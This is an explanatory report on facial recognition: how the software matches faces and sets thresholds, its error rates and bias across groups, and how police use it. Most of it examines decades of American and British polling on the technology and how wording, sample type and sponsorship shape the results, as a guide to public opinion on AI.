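# Polling on facial recognition since 2001 and what it tells us about public opinion on AI risks

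## What is facial recognition, and what can a poll about it measure?

Facial recognition is software that compares an image of a face with stored images to confirm or find out who someone is. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system for his doctoral thesis about fifty years ago, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. It compared the positions of landmarks such as the corner of the mouth, and methods like this had limited success. Developers made much more progress in the mid-2010s, when they began training large neural networks on huge collections of photographs. People now encounter the technology when they unlock a phone, go through an airport or walk past a police van. American pollsters began asking about it in September 2001, just after that month's terrorist attacks, and pollsters in several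 countries have asked since.

### From a face to a match

Facial recognition software first finds the face in a photograph or a frame of video. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be nearly the same for any two pictures of the same person, whatever the light or angle. The software compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it to raise the score when both show the same person and to lower it when they show different people. Once trained, the software can compare people it has never processed before. It counts a score above a certain threshold as a match, and the vendor or the operator chooses that threshold.

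Some British police forces set the threshold at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean the match has a 60% chance of being right. Each vendor's software has its own scale, so 0.6 may be strict on one product and very loose on another.

Software that guesses a person's age, sex or mood is a different technology, although people often call it facial recognition too. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that this software analyses one image, whereas facial recognition compares two. A poll question about shops using software to guess their customers' moods is therefore not strictly about facial recognition, though few respondents would notice the difference.

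Two pictures of the same person can score low because of poor light or a turned head, and two strangers can score high because they look alike. Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also some true matches. The clearest figures on these errors come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, which tests equipment for the British government. The laboratory tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database, a national store of custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph among roughly 180,000 stored images, and 3,914 for people who had none.

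| Threshold | Person in the database: misses per 1,000 searches | Person not in the database: false matches per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

At 0.90 the software returned no strangers but missed about one in twelve of the people it should have found. At 0.70 it missed almost nobody, but a third of the searches that should have found no one returned a stranger. At 0.80 it returned a stranger for 9.9% of the images of Black women, 0.4% of Black men and 0.04% of white people.

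These were mostly good photographs of cooperative volunteers. Systems miss more matches when the pictures are worse. According to the Federation of American Scientists, for example, one leading system missed one true match in 500 when it compared mugshots, but about one in 30 when it compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs. Footage from a street camera is harder still to match.

Choosing the match threshold is a policing decision as much as an engineering one. In 2024 Britain's police chiefs raised the threshold for the national database because the software was producing more false matches for women, Black people and people under 40. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use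 biased facial recognition technology*.

### One face or many

One-to-one matching uses a person's face to check that they are who they claim to be. Unlocking a phone is an everyday example. The phone's owner wants the match to work, so they hold still and look at the camera, and a failed match delays them by a few seconds.

One-to-many matching searches a face against a database or watchlist to find out who someone is. Each extra stored image adds a chance of a false match. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured this effect for the live system that the London and South Wales police use. With 1,000 faces on the watchlist, about one passer-by in 60,000 set off a false alert. With 10,000 faces, about one in 6,000 did. The chance of spotting someone who was on the list was 89% with either watchlist.

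Police run one-to-many searches in three ways, and the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) has cases of each. (The Home Office is the British interior ministry.)

- Retrospective facial recognition searches a recorded image after the event. South Wales Police used it on camera footage, some of it from a bus, to identify a man who had followed a woman off the bus and attacked her.
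- Live facial recognition scans passers-by in real time against a watchlist. Typically a police van with a camera parks in a busy street, and officers nearby get an alert and decide whether to stop someone. Shops have used face matching at their own premises to pick out people they suspect of shoplifting.
- In an officer-initiated search (the police term is "operator-initiated") an officer photographs a person they have already approached and checks the picture on a phone. South Wales officers did this with a 15-year-old they believed was missing, who wouldn't say who he was.

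Live facial recognition differs from the other two kinds because it processes everybody who walks past the camera, while a retrospective search starts from one picture of one unknown person. According to POST, live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, compared with 252,798 retrospective searches. Of the 2,077 alerts that the Metropolitan Police in London received in 2024–25, only ten were false. Somebody may object to live scanning just because they dislike the idea of a camera checking them against a list on the way to the shops, without thinking about errors.

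A pollster who asks about "police use of facial recognition" leaves each respondent to picture one of these, or the phone in their pocket.

### What a sample can tell us

A poll records how a sample of people answered a question worded a particular way at one time. Pollsters call the result for the whole sample the topline, and they call a breakdown by group, such as age or party, a crosstab. Neither is much of a guide to public opinion unless the sample resembles the public, and there are two main ways to get such a sample.

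In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. The Home Office paid for a survey using one in January 2025 and published the results as *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Its contractor invited 9,676 adults in England and Wales from a standing panel it had recruited through randomly chosen addresses, and got usable answers from 3,920.

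An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, many of whom answer surveys for rewards. The pollster draws respondents from the pool and weights them to resemble the population. This is cheaper and quicker, and on average less accurate. For the Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, researchers put the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind in 2021, nearly 30,000 American adults in all, and checked 28 results against official statistics. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30 the opt-in error was 11.2 points. (Pew's own panel was one of the three probability panels, so it had a stake in the result.)

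Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything. Pew Research Center found that 12% of respondents under 30 in another opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share is approximately zero. If an opt-in poll shows unusually high support among young people for some use of facial recognition, that result is therefore suspect. The opt-in samples were more accurate, however, on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three probability panels overstated by eight or nine points.

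Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little, and the margin of error says by how much. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* gave a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a pollster surveys 1,000 people and half of them support a use of facial recognition, then p, the share in support, is 0.5, and p × (1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing that by 1,000 gives 0.00025, and the square root of 0.00025 is about 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 3.1 points of the true level of support.

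The margin of error on the difference between two such polls is larger than on either one, about 4.4 points, so a move from 50% to 53% between one year and the next may be sampling error. Results for subgroups also have larger margins because they rest on far fewer people. The Home Office's sample included 207 Black respondents, which gives a margin of nearly 7 points before any other adjustment.

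Weighting is one such adjustment. People aged 16 to 24 were 10.8% of those who answered the Home Office's survey but 15.2% of the weighted sample, so each counted as about 1.4 people on average. Weighting corrects known imbalances but makes estimates less precise. The weighted sample of 3,920 people was about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,706, and the margin of error grew from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

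Pollsters can only weight by things they know about the population, such as age and region, and there are no official statistics on who cares about privacy. Corning and Singer (2008) considered this a real problem in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*, a review of more than 100 American surveys, most of them conducted by telephone. National media polls of the time had an average response rate of about 22%. Corning and Singer expected the people most worried about privacy to be the most likely to refuse, which would make the polls understate concern. They could not measure the size of this effect, and readers of those polls still can't.

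### Opinions made up on the spot

The margin of error also doesn't account for respondents who had no opinion to report. In the Home Office's survey, 34% had never heard of officer-initiated searches, but only 5% said they were unsure when the questionnaire described one and asked whether it was acceptable. So at least 29% of the sample judged something they had first heard of a few minutes earlier.

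Those answers are still useful because they show how people react to a short, fair description, which is roughly the position of a voter who sees a news item. But they depend on what the description includes, and the Home Office's four scenarios gave no error rates or thresholds. The answers are also easy to shift. About 8% of respondents (306 people) said it was never acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find suspects. When the questionnaire then listed offences, 54% of those 306 accepted it for murder, and only 30% still said "never" for every offence. Corning and Singer found a similar pattern in the American surveys, where people defended civil liberties more firmly in the abstract than when a pollster named a specific purpose. Experiments that give random halves of a sample different wordings can measure such effects.

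Polls that show a "not sure" option on screen generally get more "not sure" answers than polls that leave it out, which reduces both support and opposition. In the Home Office's survey, 64% supported police use of facial recognition, 11% opposed it and a quarter did neither. Readers who see only the 64% in a headline may assume that the other 36% were opposed.

### Accepting, trusting, worrying and wanting a law

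Polls often fail to distinguish between accepting a use of facial recognition, trusting whoever is using it, worrying about it, and wanting a law. The Home Office asked the same people about the first three, so its results can show where those attitudes differ.

The level of acceptance a poll finds depends on how its question defines acceptance. While 64% supported police use of facial recognition in general, 97% thought retrospective searches were at least sometimes acceptable, and 36% thought they were always acceptable.

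Trust and acceptance are correlated but distinct. Among respondents who did not trust the police at all, 30% still supported police use of facial recognition and 39% opposed it. Some of them presumably want murderers caught, even by police they don't trust.

People can worry about facial recognition and still support it. From a list of possible concerns, 68% picked the risk of misuse or hacking. Since 64% of the same sample were supporters, at least 32% must have been both worried and supportive. The list probably raised the 68% figure by suggesting worries that people might never have mentioned on their own. The figure is therefore a poor guide to salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds as distinct from which side they take.

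The published findings don't cover whether people want a law, and this can't be inferred from the other three answers. A person can favour police searches and still want Parliament to limit them, or be uneasy and think the existing rules are enough. The Home Office, for example, is paying for more police use of the technology while consulting on a new legal framework, because it considers the current one too complicated. The National Academies committee similarly agreed that the law should permit some uses, restrict others and probably prohibit a few. Demand for regulation here means the share of people who say they want legal limits, and how strongly and consistently they want them, so a pollster has to ask about it directly and more than once.

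### Why a forecaster of AI opinion might start here

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments are deciding how tightly to regulate these models, but polling on them is only a few years old. Facial recognition is also AI, and pollsters have asked the public about it for 25 years. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 131 million Americans now use it every day. Anyone guessing how opinion on frontier AI will respond to a scandal or a change of government can at least check how opinion on facial recognition responded to one.

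Respondents can picture facial recognition far more easily than a frontier AI model, which weakens the comparison. Facial recognition does one job, involving a camera, an officer and a suspect, whereas a frontier model does thousands of jobs and the worst harms experts warn about haven't happened. Many answers about frontier models may resemble those people gave about officer-initiated searches a few minutes after learning that such searches existed.

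## How has American opinion moved since 2001?

American pollsters have rarely asked the same question about facial recognition more than once, which makes changes in opinion hard to measure. Harris Interactive, a market research firm, asked one question four times between September 2001 and February 2004. Morning Consult, which polls people online, asked a different one in 2018, 2019 and 2025. Most other American figures come from questions asked only once.

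Comparing answers to different questions can suggest a trend that never happened. Route Fifty's *Study* (2019), an article on an American news site about state and local government, described growing comfort with face scanning based on three polls. Brookings (2018), a Washington think tank, had polled 2,000 internet users, and half of them wanted limits on police use. The Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with a largely industry-funded think tank, then reported that 59% supported police use. According to Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition*, that figure was for software that is 100% accurate, and support dropped to 39% at 80% accuracy. In Pew Research Center's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* (2019), 56% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. These polls measured different things.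 Over nearly the same months, support on Morning Consult's repeated question fell by 7 points.

### Scanning for suspected terrorists, 2001 to 2004

Harris began interviewing on 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks, using questions it had written with the privacy expert Alan Westin. McCullagh (2003), in *Americans nervous about Fed surveillance, want it anwyay*, reposted the firm's press release, which included the exact wording. Interviewers introduced ten powers that police might use "when dealing with people suspected of terrorist activity", warned that these "would also affect our civil liberties", and asked whether respondents favoured or opposed each one. One was the use of facial recognition "to scan for suspected terrorists at various locations and public events", which is roughly what police now call live facial recognition.

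The introduction's mention of terrorism probably raised support and its mention of civil liberties probably lowered it, but nobody knows by how much. Harris kept the wording the same each time, so the changes between its surveys are more informative than the level in any one of them. Corning and Singer collected the results for all ten powers, and five of them are below.

| Share in favour | Sept 2001 | March 2002 | Feb 2003 | Feb 2004 |
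|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover work in suspect groups | 93% | 88% | 81% | 80% |
| **Facial recognition to scan for suspected terrorists** | **86%** | **81%** | **77%** | **80%** |
| Closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions | 81% | 72% | 67% | 64% |
| More cameras in streets and public places | 63% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| More monitoring of mobile phones and email | 54% | 44% | 44% | 36% |

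Support for facial recognition fell by 9 points, to 77%, in 17 months, while opposition rose from 11% to 20%. Harris interviewed about 1,000 adults by telephone for each survey, including 1,012 in 2001, according to Washington Technology's *Surveys*, and 1,020 in 2004, according to MrWeb's *Continued Support for ‘Homeland Security’ Measures* (2004). With samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference between two surveys is about 3.5 points. The fall to 77% is therefore too large to be chance, but the later rise to 80% might be.

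Harris attributed the decline to the passage of time and the fading horror of the attacks, and the other items fit that explanation. All ten powers had less support in February 2004 than in September 2001, so the cause wasn't particular to facial recognition. Support for facial recognition fell by 6 points, less than for any other power except street cameras. Support for monitoring phones and email fell by 18 points.

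Without a poll from before the attacks, we can't tell whether 80% was still unusually high in 2004 or had already settled at its normal level. The closest thing to a baseline is a CBS News question about video cameras on city streets, which Corning and Singer also report. In 1998, more than half of respondents thought the cameras were a good idea and 34% thought they infringed on privacy, and the results were similar in April 2002. This suggests the attacks had little lasting effect on how people felt about being filmed in the street. But the CBS question was about crime, and it covered ordinary cameras, which don't identify people.

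### Fourteen years with almost no readings

Harris stopped asking about facial recognition after February 2004, although it asked about seven of the other powers until February 2006 and about four of those until July 2006, when support for street cameras had risen to 70%. The Harris question on facial recognition was used only once more, in a poll for TIME and CNN shortly after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. In that poll, 79% were in favour, one point below the 2004 figure. Support for street cameras was 81%, 20 points higher than in 2004, according to TIME's *Poll*. Opinion about cameras is evidently a poor guide to opinion about facial recognition.

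That poll covered 606 adults on a single day just after an attack, with a margin of error of 4 points. It can't show what people thought in an ordinary month of 2009 or 2015. For the rest of the period there are only scattered questions on related subjects. In a 2006 Ipsos-Reid survey, 5% of Americans considered themselves very knowledgeable about facial and other bodily recognition, and another 24% somewhat knowledgeable. When Morning Consult asked about facial recognition in devices in 2017, 34% had a favourable view, 39% an unfavourable one and 26% no opinion, according to Security Magazine's *Consumers Suspicious of Facial Recognition* (2017).

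The gap in polling covers the years when neural networks made facial recognition far more accurate. Nobody used a consistent question to track how Americans reacted as a tool for catching terrorists became an everyday product.

### General support, 2018 to 2025

Morning Consult asks about facial recognition without mentioning terrorism or any other purpose: "In general, do you support or oppose the use of facial recognition software?" *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) reports the most recent results, comparing the answers of about 2,000 registered voters in June 2019 with those of a similar number in August 2025.

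| Registered voters | June 2019 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support facial recognition in general | 42% | 48% |
| Party gap (Republican support minus Democratic support) | 6 points | 12 points |
| Think personal information it captures is secure | 30% | 44% |
| Think personal information it captures is not secure | 51% | 41% |

The 6-point rise in support since June 2019 is about twice the margin of error on the difference, but it looks more like a recovery than growing comfort. Morning Consult's *Voter Support for Facial Recognition Technology Slips Amid Debates Over Its Use* (2019) compares the June 2019 result, 42%, with one from August 2018, when 49% of voters were in favour. The later rise to 48% brought support back to about its 2018 level.

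Opposition changed more than support, rising from 22% in August 2018 to 38% in June 2019, while the share with no view fell from about 29% to 20%. Some people who had not thought about facial recognition in 2018 had apparently decided against it ten months later. Support among Black voters fell from 50% to 38%, a larger drop than among voters as a whole. The share of voters who wanted the government to regulate private companies' use of the software rose from 52% to 58%. Support returned to its old level, but opinion as a whole may not have, because opposition had grown so much by 2019.

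The June 2019 figures may also be unusually low. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology a month earlier, and the week before the poll the American border agency had admitted that hackers had obtained pictures from its facial recognition programme. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #190634* (2019), respondents read a summary of the breach and said how much they had heard about it, a few questions before giving their views on facial recognition and the security of its data. This may have lowered support a little, and it probably had more effect on the answers about security. Part of the 14-point rise in confidence about data security by 2025 could be due to people forgetting the breach.

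But the August 2018 survey also followed bad news. A month earlier, the American Civil Liberties Union had reported that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to people who had been arrested. Bad news alone therefore doesn't explain the swing between 2018 and 2019.

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats in 2025, but the 6-point widening of the party gap could be sampling error. The 2019 poll's full sample of adults included about 750 Democrats and 670 Republicans. With groups of that size, the margin of error is around 5 points for the gap in a single poll and around 7 for the change in the gap between two such polls. Morning Consult also reported larger than average increases in support among white voters, young people and richer households, but almost no change among poorer households. Those groups are small too, and they overlap.

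Approval of police use of facial recognition barely changed between 2018 and 2019, when general support fell. In Morning Consult's *64% of Adults OK With Law Enforcement’s Use of Facial Recognition Software* (2018), 64% of adults supported police use. In June 2019, 63% of registered voters approved of it, although only 49% of Black voters did. By August 2025, majorities approved of the use of facial recognition by the police, national security agencies, airport security, banks, schools, and makers of phones and tablets. Social media companies were the exception, at 37%. The voters who turned against facial recognition "in general" may have been thinking more of companies than of the police.

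No comparable polling covers the six years between the last two Morning Consult surveys. Pew asked Americans about police use of facial recognition in 2019 and 2021, but it changed the question. YouGov polled on facial recognition in June 2026 but used its own questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the Harris or Morning Consult question in 2026, so the latest result that can be compared with an earlier one is from August 2025.

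### Why the two series don't make one line

Most of the drop in support for facial recognition, from 80% in Harris's 2004 poll to 49% in Morning Consult's 2018 poll, comes from differences between the questions. The 2018 survey makes it possible to estimate how much.

Harris interviewed adults and Morning Consult's trend is for registered voters, but this matters little. In August 2018, 47% of all adults were in favour, compared with 49% of voters. The purpose named in the question matters far more. In the same survey, 64% of adults supported police use, 17 points more than supported facial recognition in general. Harris's question mentioned both the police and terrorists.

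The answer options and the way people gave their answers differ too. Harris's interviewers asked people by telephone whether they favoured or opposed each power, and only 2% or 3% were recorded as "not sure". In Morning Consult's online survey, about 30% of adults took neither side on the general question. A fairer comparison leaves out everyone without a view. In February 2003, 77% favoured scanning for terrorists and 20% opposed it, so 79% of those who took a side were in favour. In August 2018, 64% supported police use and 21% opposed it, so 75% of those who took a side were in favour. Measured this way, support fell by 4 points rather than 31.

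Those 4 points don't measure change either, because catching terrorists is a narrower and more popular purpose than police work in general, and people may answer an interviewer differently than they answer questions on a screen. Other pollsters' figures are just as hard to fit into a trend. Security Magazine's *Independent poll says 68% of Americans support facial recognition* reported on a Schoen Cooperman Research survey of 1,000 adults, and the 68% is about 20 points above any of Morning Consult's general results.

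### How much has really changed

Questions that pollsters repeated show no sign of a steady rise or decline in support over the whole period. Approval of scanning for terrorists fell by between 3 and 9 points from its peak in September 2001 to February 2004, allowing for sampling error. The only later reading, from 2013, was one point lower, well within sampling error. General support was practically the same in 2025 as in 2018, with a dip of 6 or 7 points in between. Larger changes came in opposition, which rose by 16 points in ten months, and in confidence about data security, which rose by 14 points in six years.

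Even these figures are a little too precise, because the margins of error treat the samples as random and weighting can't correct everything in Morning Consult's online interviews. Harris warned that refusals and question wording were probably more serious problems than sampling error, and that it could not quantify them. Opinion could also have swung 10 points and back between 2004 and 2013, or between 2019 and 2025, without any repeated poll picking it up.

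## How much do the answers depend on the question's wording?

Harris Interactive ran two telephone surveys of about 1,000 American adults each in late September 2001 and got very different answers about face scanning. Between 19 and 24 September, 86% favoured using it to look for suspected terrorists. Between 26 and 29 September, only 28% said a face scan at airports would be extremely or very valuable. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in a week, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

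Identix, a fingerprint company, paid for the later survey. According to the descriptions Corning and Singer reproduce, interviewers told respondents that fingerprint scans were highly accurate and promised that the system would destroy innocent people's prints immediately. They said the face scan would capture everyone within range without their permission or knowledge, and that it was more likely to confuse people who looked alike. About three-quarters of respondents rated the fingerprint scan extremely or very valuable.

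The 58-point gap between the two surveys exaggerates the effect of wording, because the answer scales differed. Another 44% called the face scan "somewhat valuable", so 72% saw at least some value in it. Many people who favour a measure probably think it only somewhat valuable, so the 14-point gap that remains after including those answers is a fairer estimate.

### The word "your"

A split-sample experiment gives random halves of one sample different wordings, so it can show which phrase made the difference, which a comparison of two separate surveys can't. Pew ran two of these experiments in 2002 and 2006, also reported by Corning and Singer. Half the respondents said whether they favoured the government monitoring "your personal telephone calls and e-mails" to curb terrorism, and the other half got the same question without "your". Pew did the same with a question about credit card purchases.

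| Share in favour of monitoring | With "your" | Without "your" |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and emails, August 2002 | 22% | 33% |
| Calls and emails, December 2006 | 22% | 34% |
| Credit card purchases, August 2002 | 32% | 43% |
| Credit card purchases, December 2006 | 26% | 42% |

Dropping the word "your" from the question raised support by 11 to 16 points, well outside the margin of error on the difference, which is about 6 points at most. With "your" in the question, people imagine an official reading their own messages, but without it they can imagine a suspect's. Corning and Singer also found across many surveys that people tolerate surveillance better when they don't expect it to affect them.

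Harris's question on monitoring phones and email got 44% support in both March 2002 and February 2003, 22 points more than Pew's version, which included the word "your". Leaving out "your" accounts for about half of the gap. Harris also presented its list as powers for dealing with terrorism suspects, which probably explains some of the rest.

Nobody appears to have tested the effect of the word "your" in questions about facial recognition. The nearest evidence is in Schoen Cooperman Research's *SIA Facial Recognition Study* (2020), a survey for the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security equipment. The survey found that 66% favoured police use of facial recognition, but 57% were comfortable with having their own face in a database used for public safety.

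### Four polls on one phone-records programme

In May 2006 the press revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Four pollsters asked about the programme within eight days.

| Pollster | What the question mentioned | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Investigating terrorism; billions of phone numbers; three phone companies | 43% | 51% |
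| CBS News | Reducing the threat of terrorism | 51% | 44% |
| Fox News | Detecting possible terrorist activity; nobody listening in | 52% | 41% |
| ABC News and *Washington Post* | Identifying terrorism suspects; nobody listening in; "acceptable" or not | 63% | 35% |

The highest and lowest results differ by 20 points, although the interviews were only a day or two apart. Sampling error on that difference is between 5 and 6 points. Corning and Singer attribute the 63% to the two mentions of terrorism and the assurance that nobody was listening to calls. But the Fox question contained the same assurance and got 52%. The word "acceptable" may have mattered more, since people can find something acceptable without approving of it. In the same CBS interview, 51% of respondents approved of the government collecting the records, but only 32% thought phone companies should share them.

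Pew tested such phrases in an experiment in July 2013, after leaks about government surveillance had again led to contradictory polls. For Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013), interviewers read each of 2,002 adults one of 16 versions of a question about collecting communications data. Adding "with court approval" raised support by 12 points, and describing the programme as part of anti-terrorism efforts raised it by 9. Asking about phone calls instead of emails made no difference. Support was 41% for the most favourable wording and 16% for the least favourable. The effects were similar for Republicans and Democrats and across age groups.

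These phrases affect answers because most respondents know little about the programme and rely on what the question tells them. A named purpose gives them a benefit to weigh and suggests who the targets are, while court approval suggests that somebody oversees the programme. This also explains much of the 17-point gap in August 2018 between support for police use and support for facial recognition in general.

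Naming a purpose can also reduce support. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, published a poll of 1,018 Americans in which 78% supported using facial recognition to find a kidnapped child and 39% supported using it to check for face masks. This gap has more to do with what people think of the two uses than with wording.

People are also kinder to programmes that already exist. None of Pew's 16 versions, which all asked what people "would" favour, got majority support. In a separate Pew survey at about the same time, 50% approved and 44% disapproved of the government's actual data collection. Licence-plate readers, the roadside cameras that record passing cars, show a similar pattern. In a survey of 1,435 American adults published in September 2026, the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, 54% opposed police use of the cameras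 in their community. Yet 60% of the same people wanted forces that already had the cameras to keep them, most of them with new restrictions, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*. (ALPR stands for automated licence-plate reader.)

### Limits "even if"

Some questions tell respondents what they would give up under a policy. The Center for Data Innovation surveyed 3,151 American internet users in December 2018, and Castro published the questions in full in *Few Americans Want Government to Limit Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

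| Government should strictly limit facial recognition... | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 26% | 45% |
| even if stores can't use it to reduce shoplifting | 24% | 49% |
| even if airports can't use it to speed up security lines | 20% | 54% |
| even if it comes at the expense of public safety | 18% | 55% |

Respondents had to assume that limits would make them less safe, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Somebody who thinks sensible limits would not reduce safety could not say so. The survey had no question slanted the other way, such as whether police should use the software even if it leads to wrongful arrests.

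Its questions about errors come closest. Support for police use was 59% when the software was described as 100% accurate, 47% at 90% and 39% at 80%. Mentioning a flaw therefore reduced support for police use by 20 points, compared with the 8-point drop in support for limits when a drawback of limits was mentioned. The 20-point figure is probably an overestimate, because respondents who see the three accuracy figures one after another may feel they should vary their answers. "Right 80% of the time" is also vague, because it doesn't distinguish between missing a suspect and flagging a stranger.

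The 26% in the first row depends on the word "strictly" and on the question covering every use at once. Half of the internet users in the 2018 Brookings poll wanted limits on police use. In Britain, 55% agreed in 2019 that the government should limit police use, according to a survey cited in *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*. The surveys differ in country as well as wording, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of either.

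### "Not sure" and the habit of agreeing

Two polls on government databases show how much leaving out a "not sure" option can inflate both support and opposition. In December 2002 the *Los Angeles Times* asked about a planned Defense Department database that would combine phone calls, purchases and medical records. 31% supported it, 36% opposed it, and 28% chose the option of saying they hadn't heard enough. A few months later another pollster, which didn't offer that option, asked whether government searches of existing databases, such as those for Social Security, were appropriate. 49% said yes and 42% said no.

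Support rose by 18 points overall, and by 8 points, from 46% to 54%, among people who took a side. Some of that must come from the difference in databases, because searching existing records sounds less alarming than building a new store of everyone's records. But the comparison suggests that more than half of the 18-point rise comes from people who had no view until the question required one.

In an extreme case, NetChoice asked in its poll whether the government should respond to concerns about bias in facial recognition by banning the tool or by working with providers to improve it. There was no third answer, and 83% chose improvement. Most of the poll's other questions had an "unsure" option, and on nearly all of those, between 12% and 28% of respondents chose it.

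Some respondents also agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because it is quicker than thinking. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The young people who told Pew they could operate a nuclear submarine were respondents of this kind. In the NetChoice poll, 45% said that facial recognition should be the only basis for a criminal investigation, while 60% said police could use it to generate leads backed up by other evidence. The two add up to 105%, so at least 5% agreed with both. Many of the 45% probably missed the word "only".

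Schoen Cooperman Research asked respondents whether they agreed with eight favourable statements about facial recognition, and agreement ranged from 47% to 78%. A fairer test would give half the sample the opposite statement, which none of the industry surveys did. If 68% of one half agreed that the technology can make society safer and 40% of the other half agreed that it can make society less safe, the habit of agreeing with statements would be inflating both figures.

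### Who paid for the poll

Sponsors influence results mainly by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. When an industry poll asks a plain question, its result can match those of other polls. The Security Industry Association found 66% support for police use, close to the 64% Morning Consult found in 2018, even though the association's respondents had just read eight favourable statements.

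The loaded questions came later in the survey. One asked people to choose between two views of facial recognition. The first came with several arguments, that it is non-invasive, makes investigations more accurate and reduces physical contact between police and the public. The second was that it invades privacy and police should not use it. People chose the first by 54% to 24%, but anyone who thought it invaded privacy and still wanted police to use it for murders had no suitable answer. The survey then listed ten benefits and no drawbacks, asking after each one whether it made people more supportive.

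Headlines can distort the results further. The trade press reported that 68% of Americans supported facial recognition. In the poll itself, 68% agreed that it "can make society safer", and the same share favoured its use by banks. A smaller share, 59%, had a favourable view of the technology, which is still 11 points above Morning Consult's latest figure for general support.

Industry polls can disagree with each other just as widely. In NetChoice's poll, 65% wanted the government to pass new rules when the public is concerned about a police tool such as facial recognition, while 13% wanted a ban and 22% wanted the police to regulate themselves. Only 26% in the Center for Data Innovation's survey wanted strict limits. NetChoice offered "new rules" as the middle of three options, whereas the only form of regulation the Center for Data Innovation offered was to "strictly limit" the technology.

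The same goes for shops. In the 2020 Security Industry Association survey, 51% favoured retail stores and businesses using facial recognition. In March 2026 Harris polled 2,089 adults for LiveView Technologies, which sells security cameras, and 79% said it was acceptable for businesses to match faces against a list of known violent offenders, according to TechBuzz News (2026). The word "acceptable" and the mention of violent offenders probably explain more of the 28-point gap than the six years between the surveys. The company also reported that 63% worried the technology could be used to monitor them for attending a protest.

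Licence-plate readers allow the most direct comparison of a sponsor's poll with others. Hanwha Vision America, a camera maker, announced 77.9% support in 2026, according to 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?*. The National Policing Institute found 34.6% support, and CivicScience, a polling company, found 43%. But Hanwha's total included 34.8% who would support the cameras only with strict oversight, so the comparable figure from the Institute's survey is the 60% who would keep existing cameras with or without new restrictions. That reduces the gap between Hanwha and the Institute from 43 points to about 18, some of which may come from the samples, since the Institute used an opt-in panel.

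Campaign groups also choose which topics their surveys cover. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* reports a June 2025 survey of over 2,000 adults, carried out with Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation. The survey covered what people knew about the law on police use, a subject missing from the three American industry questionnaires. Discovering how little they know about the law may well make respondents warier in later questions, just as reading ten benefits may make them keener.

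### Experiments on facial recognition itself

Newer experiments suggest that information changes opinion on facial recognition less easily than opinion on phone records. Across the three studies in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (2024), Americans were generally comfortable with government use for serious crimes and at airports, and often uncomfortable with casual use in public spaces. One study first gave participants negative information about the software's accuracy, and they remained strongly comfortable with the targeted uses. This seems inconsistent with the 20-point drop in the Center for Data Innovation's survey. The most likely explanation is that people take an error rate stated in the question as a literal condition when they answer, but can ignore background information.

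The National Policing Institute also found small effects. Accurate but one-sided messages about licence-plate readers shifted policy preferences by 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. The Institute contrasts this with the 57.5% who said safeguards of their choice would increase their support, and concludes that governance changes opinion and messaging doesn't. But the 57.5% is based on people's predictions about themselves, while the messaging figures measure a shift in their answers. Schoen Cooperman's finding that up to 62% said a benefit made them more supportive relies on the same sort of prediction.

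Support can also depend on what a pollster calls the technology. In *Facial Recognition & Sponsorship*, a survey experiment on American policing, Gunderson varied the type of AI and found more support for facial recognition than for AI tools in general, particularly among white and Republican respondents. People may find a familiar tool with an obvious job less worrying than "AI". Whether a police chief or a private body backed the tool made little difference.

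All these experiments assume that people say what they think, but they may not do so where criticizing the government is risky. A list experiment avoids this problem by hiding whether each person agrees with a sensitive statement. A random half of the sample sees a list of harmless statements, and the other half sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.

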